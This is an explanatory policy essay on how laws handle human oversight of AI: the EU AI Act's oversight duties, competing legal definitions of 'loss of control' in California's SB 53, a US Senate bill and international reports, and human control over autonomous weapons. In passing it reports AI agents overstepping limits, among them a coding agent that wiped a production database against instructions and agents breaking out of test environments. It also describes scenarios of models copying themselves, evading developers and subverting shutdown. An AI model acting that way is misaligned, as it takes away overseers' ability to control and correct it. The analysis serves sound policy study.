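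The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, stop using it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Otherwise the deployer may organise its staff and resources as it likes. Article 14 therefore deals mainly with technical control and Article 26 with institutional control, but neither mentions the overseer's independence or specifies how much time a person needs for each case.

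A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for instance by matching faces on a camera feed to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. The recital explaining this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the system's operator. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most obvious users of such systems, are exempt where applying the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

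Politicians and executives tend to reduce all this to the phrase "human in the loop". *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes a person in the loop from someone "on the loop", who watches a system that runs by itself and steps in when necessary, and someone "in command", who keeps ultimate authority over it. Article 14 uses none of these terms. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision outside biometric identification, which is less than the phrase suggests. Its requirements go further in other respects, because the phrase doesn't specify whether the person in the loop understands the system, has had any training, may disagree with it or can switch it off.

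### Negotiating the wording

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. Industry groups lobbied over which systems had to comply. The Council wanted to exempt Annex III systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed this exemption in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) but preferred the Parliament's test, which asked whether a system posed a "significant risk" of harm. That October, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for technology companies, asked for the Parliament's test combined with a stronger version of what it called the Council's "condition on human oversight".

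Lobbyists were using human oversight here as a reason for exemption. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Under the Council's exemption, a system could stay out of the high-risk class because a person made the real decision, and then nobody would have to give that person training or a stop button. This makes sense for software that only reformats CVs, but much less for software that ranks applicants, because the person who formally decides may depend on the ranking. The final Act exempts an Annex III system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, so most software that scores job applicants should still count as high-risk.

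The Parliament also wanted providers to inform overseers about automation bias. The final Article 14 requires that the system enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. This is a modest demand, because people can know about a bias and still have it, and providers do not have to show that their warnings change anyone's behavior.

Bitkom argued that lawmakers should reduce the demands on deployers, whose monitoring and reporting duties it called a disproportionate bureaucratic hurdle. It also feared that a duty to consult workers' representatives would discourage companies from using AI. Article 26 of the final Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives, but not to consult them. Bitkom also opposed letting member states pass laws more favourable to employees, arguing that this would undermine the single market, but the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke (2026), a law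 firm, shows that the Act allows such laws. Many other groups lobbied on these points, so the results are a poor measure of Bitkom's influence.

### A recruiter with a ranked list

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, gives an example from hiring. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, based on what it learned from 1,000 earlier applicants. A hiring manager then decides whom to invite and may ignore the score. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and a bad transcript can lower the score of someone who would be good at the job.

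Suppose 400 people apply and the manager has one eight-hour day to choose 20 of them. If she needs five minutes to assess each recording properly, she can get through 96. She will probably start at the top of the list, so the other 304 will include anyone ranked low because their recording was badly transcribed. She has the right to override their scores, but she won't get to those applicants. If she is busier still, she may just approve the top 20, which gives the same result as if she had not been involved.

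Her employer could still present reasonable evidence of compliance. The software came with a manual, an explanation of the scores, a warning about over-reliance, an override and an off switch. The employer trained her and put her authority in writing. A regulator might answer that nobody could "effectively" oversee 400 applications in a day, or that "necessary support" has to include enough time. Those are good arguments, but the Act's wording does not settle whether they are right.

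The arrangement is realistic. *Introduction and background*, from the research project AEQUITAS, describes a recruitment firm whose AI tool ranks candidates in a database by their similarity to the job profile before recruiters review, interview and shortlist them. Many companies may have weaker documentation than the employer described above. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

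A lot will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The hiring manager would pass a checklist. An experiment could add badly transcribed recordings from strong applicants to her pile and count how many of those applicants she rescued. On the schedule above, she would rescue very few.

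### Whether overseers catch errors

Ben Green, a critic of how governments use algorithms, raised the basic objection to human oversight in 2022, while the Act was still a draft. He argued that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" and that policies relying on them "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). He wanted "institutional oversight" to replace human oversight as the main safeguard, which would shift attention from the employee to the organisation that chose the algorithm.

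The European Commission's research body, the Joint Research Centre, later tested the matter in an experiment. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. Each added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a measure of work. Each also received a loan of about €4.30, which was tripled, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent, while the "fair" models left out both.

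In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw advice from a fair model and 477 saw advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. All the professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

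The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the gender difference but did not reduce the nationality bias. The discriminatory model led them to favour men, and its advice also disadvantaged Italians. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI, so the fair model did not stop them from favouring the kind of applicant they already liked.

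The professionals often disagreed with the model, so automation bias was not the main problem. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They did not do an overseer's job of separating good advice from bad.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone "is insufficient to prevent discrimination". That is fair, but the professionals ignored so much of the generic model's advice that they may well have discriminated less than it would have by itself. The experiment couldn't test this because it only compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, and had no group in which the model decided alone. The professionals also chose between two applicants at a time, so the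 study provides little evidence about applicants ranked so low on a long list that nobody looks at them.

The 13 professionals who gave interviews saw themselves as representing their employers, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. A stop button would not solve this problem. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues' longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), therefore recommends that organisations monitor the results of decisions, show decision-makers data about their own biases and let them explain why they overrode the AI.

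Better explanations may not help much either. The generic model's advice already showed how much each characteristic, including gender, counted towards an applicant's grade. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also cites a 2024 study by Julia Cecil and colleagues, in which explanations did not reduce the harm done by incorrect AI advice in a personnel selection task.

### What effective oversight would take

The usual reply to Green is that most overseers have had badly designed jobs, and that people could do better with proper training, time and authority. Practitioners quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* take roughly this view, though they warn against treating oversight as a catch-all. The Dagstuhl researchers develop it much further, defining human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system, and intervene when necessary, to reduce the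 risks of using it for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. This standard is harder to meet than Article 14's list of abilities, because an employer could give the hiring manager all five abilities and still reject the same people.

In their account, monitoring works if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention works if the overseer is able to act and the circumstances allow it. Being able to act takes skill and willingness as well as formal authority, and the professionals who deferred to their employers would fall short on this requirement. In the hiring example, a warning about transcription errors would help make the relevant information available by identifying the recordings the manager should check, regardless of their place in the ranking.

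The framework also divides oversight among several people. The manager judges individual applicants, a technician monitors whether scores are diverging between groups, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is one of fairness. Either the technician or the compliance officer can stop the scoring software. This division is the best way to address the problem of the 304 unseen applicants, since a technician can see in the totals that people with a certain accent are doing badly even if nobody has watched their recordings. But in the hiring case, the researchers found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The two-person rule for biometric identification could share this risk.

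None of this is evidence that the approach works. The researchers filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which exposed gaps in the plans, but they did not measure whether any overseer caught more errors. They acknowledge that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, that productivity targets reward quick approval, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to check it. The Joint Research Centre's experiment doesn't refute the approach, though, because the professionals in it received a warning but no training in oversight.

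Money may be the larger obstacle. Assessing all 400 applicants at five minutes each would take the manager more than 33 hours, and an employer willing to pay for those hours would have had much less reason to buy the software.

### The postponement

Employers have longer than they expected before the Act's high-risk rules apply. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that systems already on the market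 can get a grace period.

The Omnibus did not postpone the main duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, although some in the industry had asked for that too. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They cover the model itself and are separate from Article 14. The Code of Practice that accompanies them has its own definition of loss of control. If a company builds such a model into software for ranking applicants, the software can still be a high-risk system.

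AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just giving advice, fit the Act less well. In March 2026, CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, proposed amending the Act's definition of AI to cover systems that take autonomous actions. It warned that such systems can act rapidly and "with reduced human oversight".

Supporters of the delay argued that it was needed for legal certainty. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE warned of a "compliance cliff" because the technical standards and official guidance were not ready. It wanted lawmakers to pass the postponement separately and quickly, leaving more time to consider substantive changes. FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* reported that civil society groups warned the delay could substantially weaken AI governance at a critical moment.

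The two sides were describing the same gap. A company can't easily prove that it has met an unfinished standard, and a job applicant whom the software ranks 350th must wait another 16 months for whatever protection Article 14 offers. EU data protection law already gives her a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. But an employer can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated because a manager approved it, and the law on human oversight, which might have provided a test of the quality of that approval, does not yet apply.

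The Commission welcomed the deal but said it was "deeply concerned" about the deadlines for two follow-up tasks, in a statement published by the Council of the European Union (2026). By August 2027 it must issue guidelines on how the high-risk rules fit with existing product law. It must also decide whether to limit some of the Act's requirements for products where that law already gives equal or better protection. It could therefore relax some of the rules for AI in products a year before they take effect.

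## "Loss of control" in laws and official reports

The EU's rules on human oversight assume that somebody is supervising the system. Lawmakers have also started to legislate for cases in which supervision fails, which they usually call "loss of control". An international report, an EU code of practice and a bill in the US Senate each define the phrase differently, and a California statute uses it without a definition. A coding agent that ignores one instruction would count as a loss of control under the Senate bill, whereas the international report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

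### From warning to statute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the worry about losing control of AI to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. In a study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works on advanced AI and its dangers and found that most didn't use the phrase "loss of control". They suspect it is a fairly new name for this kind of threat.

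Governments took up the phrase "loss of control" around the Bletchley summit, where it was on the agenda. In the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), ministers cited it among the risks when they asked companies to publish their safety policies. The EU's code followed in July 2025. On 29 September 2025, less than two years after the summit, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53, which put the phrase into statute. On the same day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill in Washington.

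Other industries had no single definition of "loss of control" for lawmakers to adopt. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, or that a remote pilot can't command a drone. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. In cybersecurity it can mean that someone has gained unauthorised access to personal data.

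### Four texts compared

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted a scenario as loss of control only if there was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether the definition covered a system that people could bring back under control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition settles this by including scenarios where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It also separates these scenarios from the unwanted outputs that AI systems already produce.

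The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) concerns the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

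California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if the damage is large enough.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the U.S. Congress, lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". The first is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Others include going beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals and subverting shutdown. Only the seventh, unpredictable behaviour "harmful to humanity", mentions harm.

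| Text | Who or what is out of control | Intent or misalignment | Harm needed | Whether people can regain control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | One or more general-purpose AI systems, outside anyone's control | Not required, though the report concentrates on systems that actively undermine control | None stated | Only at extreme cost, or not at all |
| EU Code of Practice | A model that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down | Not required; misalignment is one possible origin | None in the definition, but a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market | Possibly; difficulty of reversal is only a contributing characteristic |
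| SB 53, critical safety incident | A frontier model; the law does not specify whose control | Not required | Any death or bodily injury | Irrelevant |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | A frontier model that evades its developer or user | Not specified | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Irrelevant |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | An AI system that departs from what its designers or operators intended | Not required; unintended goals are one of seven tests | None under six of the seven tests | Irrelevant |

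### Which events would count

Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This incident would meet at least two of the seven tests in the Senate bill. It would not meet California's test, because nobody was hurt, or the international report's, because people could easily stop the agent.

The EU code is harder to apply. Read literally, it could cover the agent, since the user could not "reliably direct" it. Stix and colleagues reject that reading for two reasons. The better reason is that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely, and one lost database does not meet that test. Their other reason is that the scenarios researchers describe are all much bigger, but what worries researchers doesn't settle what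 a regulator could enforce.

Suppose a model copies itself to servers in several countries and nobody can remove it, but it hasn't yet hurt anyone. This would count as loss of control under the international report's definition and probably under the EU code's. In California it would not be a reportable loss of control, and the clause on stolen or copied model weights would not cover it either, because both require death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report it only if the model also met the law's separate test for deceiving its developer. California's definition depends on whether somebody was hurt, while the international report's depends on whether people can recover control, so California's is not a compromise between the strict and loose definitions.

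Researchers disagree on the same point. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the view that losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself with the more common view that it is a hazard, a state of affairs that may lead to harm. The Senate bill fits the first view and California's reporting rule fits the second.

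The Senate bill's definition is very broad, but it would have less effect than California's. It would determine what the Energy Department collected data on when testing advanced models. Developers would not be fined because a model disobeyed someone. They would have to join the testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and anyone who released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that developers would need approval before release, but the bill's text contains no approval step.

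### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues wanted to give policymakers a more precise vocabulary, so they divided the subject by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation:** an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
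- **Bounded loss of control:** an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** an event of the greatest severity that is also permanent, such as human extinction.

The study searched the 130 works for scenarios that explained how an AI system could cause a particular outcome, to see which degree of loss of control researchers usually have in mind. It found 40 that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. Two involved engineered pandemics, two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure, and the other four involved one each of a large war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

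They then converted each estimate into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{damage in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71, so none was a deviation. Eight were bounded and four were strict. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should not cover events below the boundary, which include everything AI systems had done by then.

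The graph can't support that inference because Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both of its axes, severity and persistence. They say the two are nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, but they can easily differ. A market crash that lasts an hour might cost billions, and a program that nobody can delete might do almost no damage for years.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is also arbitrary. Because it is logarithmic, damage of just $1 million scores 41. They put human extinction at the top of the scale, which works out at less than $70,000 for each person alive. They took the lower boundary from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyber-attack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and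 hurricanes. Because they chose the higher figure, they would call it a deviation if a model evaded its developer and destroyed $1.2 billion of property, even though the damage would be large enough for California to call it catastrophic.

Stix and colleagues unsurprisingly found no small scenarios, since they were reading works about the dangers of future AI, and people writing about those dangers had little reason to describe a deleted database. They also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its harm was too uncertain to estimate. Their three degrees are still useful terms, and they say they never meant the boundaries to be exact.

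### False alarms and missed warnings

Stix and colleagues want a higher threshold mainly because they think loose definitions lead to false alarms. If every disobedient chatbot counts as a loss of control, the public and officials may come to dismiss the whole subject as speculation. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the term "poorly defined to date". That paper adds that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail has technically produced a loss-of-control event. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the international report's definition because it limits emergency response to catastrophic and existential cases, which need different treatment from the rest.

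But a definition that covers only disasters could exclude the events that would have warned of them. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that control will most likely slip away gradually, and proposes graded warning levels so people can step in early. Stix and colleagues partly agree. They accept that deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", and that it may be hard to identify when people lost control.

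Both concerns are reasonable because they apply to different decisions. An official who can order a data centre to shut down needs a high threshold, since a false alarm would be very expensive. An official who collects incident reports can use a much lower one, because an unnecessary report does little harm. Problems arise when lawmakers use one definition for both decisions, or apply the high threshold to reporting.

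California did the second of these. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explained that governments need to hear about incidents such as loss of control so that they can intervene before a catastrophe. Under the law, however, developers must report a loss of control only after it has killed or injured somebody. They then have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the clause on deceptive models can require a report before anyone is hurt. The first serious test of these definitions came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments.

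### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In SB 1047, safety meant preventing disasters, and that duty fell on the developer. Before training one of the largest models, a company would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. It would have had to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to hire an outside auditor every year. An early draft, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), would also have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications, but legislators removed the division from the bill before the final vote.

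Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the bill required little more than the tests companies had already promised to carry out. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, arguing that it would drive developers out of the state and discourage companies from releasing open models, and that the matter belonged to the federal government. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

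Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, their final report strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to include its findings. In the new bill, safety meant that developers had to disclose how they managed catastrophic risk and then do what they had said. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously.

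The law imposes no general duty to prevent a catastrophe, and it doesn't require a shutdown capability or an audit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill still required yearly outside audits from 2030 when it stood in its mid-2025 form, but the final text requires only that a large developer describe how it approaches the use of third parties. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes a version in which the state's attorney general could change the definition of a large developer by regulation, whereas under the enacted law the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

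A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Companies' incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will mainly see anonymised annual summaries, beginning in 2027. The Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions every year, but "critical safety incident" is not among them. Developers will therefore decide first what "loss of control" means, and the attorney general can challenge them in court.

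Newsom presented the law as a model for other states, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes him on "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as a way to gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It calls the result "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk. That is the right question, because a company could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and comply with most of the law.

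### New York's RAISE Act

New York went through a similar process with a single bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed the legislature in June 2025. That October, while the bill still awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025) noted that two similar state laws might be harder for the federal government to override. The version legislators passed would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set a lower threshold for reporting incidents than California's law. Developers would have had to report a model acting by itself in a way no user had requested if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured.

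Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release and brought most of the text into line with California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and gained an office in its financial regulator to oversee large developers. California has no equivalent office. The act takes effect in January 2027.

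### Wording, scope and lobbying

The wording of the definitions probably doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. Both covered the same kinds of disaster and set numerical thresholds for the damage. Scope, his stated objection, doesn't explain it well either, because SB 53 also singles out the largest models and adds a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. The legislature wrote in the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

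The clearest difference is in what developers have to do. SB 1047 would have held them responsible for failing to take reasonable care, while SB 53 holds them responsible mainly for what they publish, report and promise. Hochul's amendments moved New York in the same direction. Lobbying probably explains part of the change, given the heavy campaign over SB 1047, but the experts' report probably does too, since it gave Newsom a version he could support. Nobody can tell how much each contributed with only a couple of bills to compare.

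The Senate bill is even weaker evidence about the effect of wording. It has the loosest definition and has made the least progress. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. But the bill would also force companies to hand over their code and model weights, and would have officials develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Either provision would attract opposition however the bill defined loss of control. MIRI, a research institute that wants much stricter limits on AI, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as "an exciting step" with only small faults. Members of Congress have since proposed other frontier AI bills, and none has become law.

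Wording matters more once a law is in force. California counts deception by a model if it materially raises catastrophic risk. If the same test applied to loss of control, a developer would have to report a model that had copied itself and could no longer be recalled, even before it injured anyone.

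## Human control over weapons

Diplomats began arguing about autonomous weapons in 2014, years before legislators took up "loss of control". Campaigners and many governments want a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but the US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The difference between control and judgment matters most after launch, because a commander who thinks carefully before releasing a weapon has exercised judgment even if nobody can then call it back.

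### What each phrase requires

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. The directive doesn't ban such weapons.

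Most of the rules in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons concern design and testing. Tests must give confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within the period and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Operator-supervised weapons that intercept missiles to protect crewed ships and bases don't need this review.

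The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that the amount could vary with the circumstances and that manual control of the weapon wasn't required. On that reading, a person can exercise enough judgment by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon.

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, but no treaty defines it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has developed one of the more detailed versions. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature. States would limit how long a weapon operates, over what area, on what scale and in which situations,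 for example by allowing it only where there are no civilians. People would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

The loop terms from the debate over the EU's AI Act aren't enough to tell whether a weapon meets either standard. People are "in the loop" if they approve an attack, "on the loop" if they can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither. These terms describe only a person's role at the moment of attack, whereas both standards also depend on earlier decisions about targets, areas and time limits. A crew that fires a homing missile at a warship on an otherwise empty sea is out of the loop after launch, but it knows fairly precisely what the missile will hit. The officers in *Signals in the Noise* who approved targets in twenty seconds were in the loop but knew much less about what they were attacking.

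The terms "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" may describe the policy for using a weapon rather than the weapon itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can act autonomously but are semi-autonomous only because policy requires an operator to choose the targets. A change of orders could remove the operator from that decision without any change to the weapon.

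### A drone with an hour to search

Suppose a commander sends out a drone that is allowed, for one hour, to attack any mobile rocket launcher it finds in a square ten kilometres on each side. Surveillance shows several launchers in the square and no civilians. A bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could cross the square in ten minutes, so this information may be out of date long before the hour ends. After forty minutes the drone finds a launcher with a bus parked beside it.

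Under the directive, the drone is an autonomous weapon because it picks the individual launchers. Senior officials would have had to approve it before the commander received it. The commander must judge whether the attack is lawful, including whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The area and the hour must suit the mission and the conditions in which engineers tested the drone. After that, the commander does not have to watch the drone or approve the strike.

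It is less clear whether the commander must be able to cancel the strike. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the directive as requiring that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways. That requirement may not cover a drone that destroys a launcher with something else parked next to it, because the drone is still doing what its designers intended.

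The Red Cross proposal would allow the launcher as a target but not most other parts of the mission. The commander would have to either close the road or make the square smaller and the hour shorter until nobody could enter unnoticed. The commander would also have to keep a working link to the drone throughout, so that an operator could see the bus and cancel the strike. If the link failed, the drone would have to stop attacking because nobody could intervene. A stricter reading of "meaningful human control", which requires a person to approve every strike, would rule out the mission altogether.

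### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which never uses the phrase "human judgment". It requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition could lead to a stricter rule than the present one, since a commander can't correct a drone that is out of radio contact. But the memorandum also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and whoever rewrites the directive could give that goal more weight.

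The deadline passed on 3 September. The department does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, although it could have revised the text without announcing it. In June, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite (Gallego 2026). He asked how the department would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

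The directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would change that. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify more of what the phrase requires. Weapons would have to allow supervision, include some way to intervene or terminate, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The commander in the example would at least need a way to call the drone back, and investigators could find out whether the drone had registered the bus.

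The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the committee was not hostile to them. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. Liang attributes the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, including its pressure on Anthropic, which had refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Outsiders have little means of checking whether the department follows its own rules. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which weapons had gone through the directive's review, officials repeatedly declined to answer. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's broader guidelines for responsible AI. Officials acknowledged that weapons projects did not always closely follow them, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible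 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). A stricter phrase would do little good without staff who had time to apply it, and the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The department is meanwhile organising to use far more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new four-star command should begin work by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win "the cost exchange" by using cheap drones to destroy expensive equipment. People will pilot some of those drones remotely, but one operator can pilot only a limited number, and large numbers will be much cheaper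 to run if the drones can find their own targets.

### The talks at the UN

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. They held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reports that in one past round of talks, Russia and the United States objected to calling human control a critical issue for discussion.

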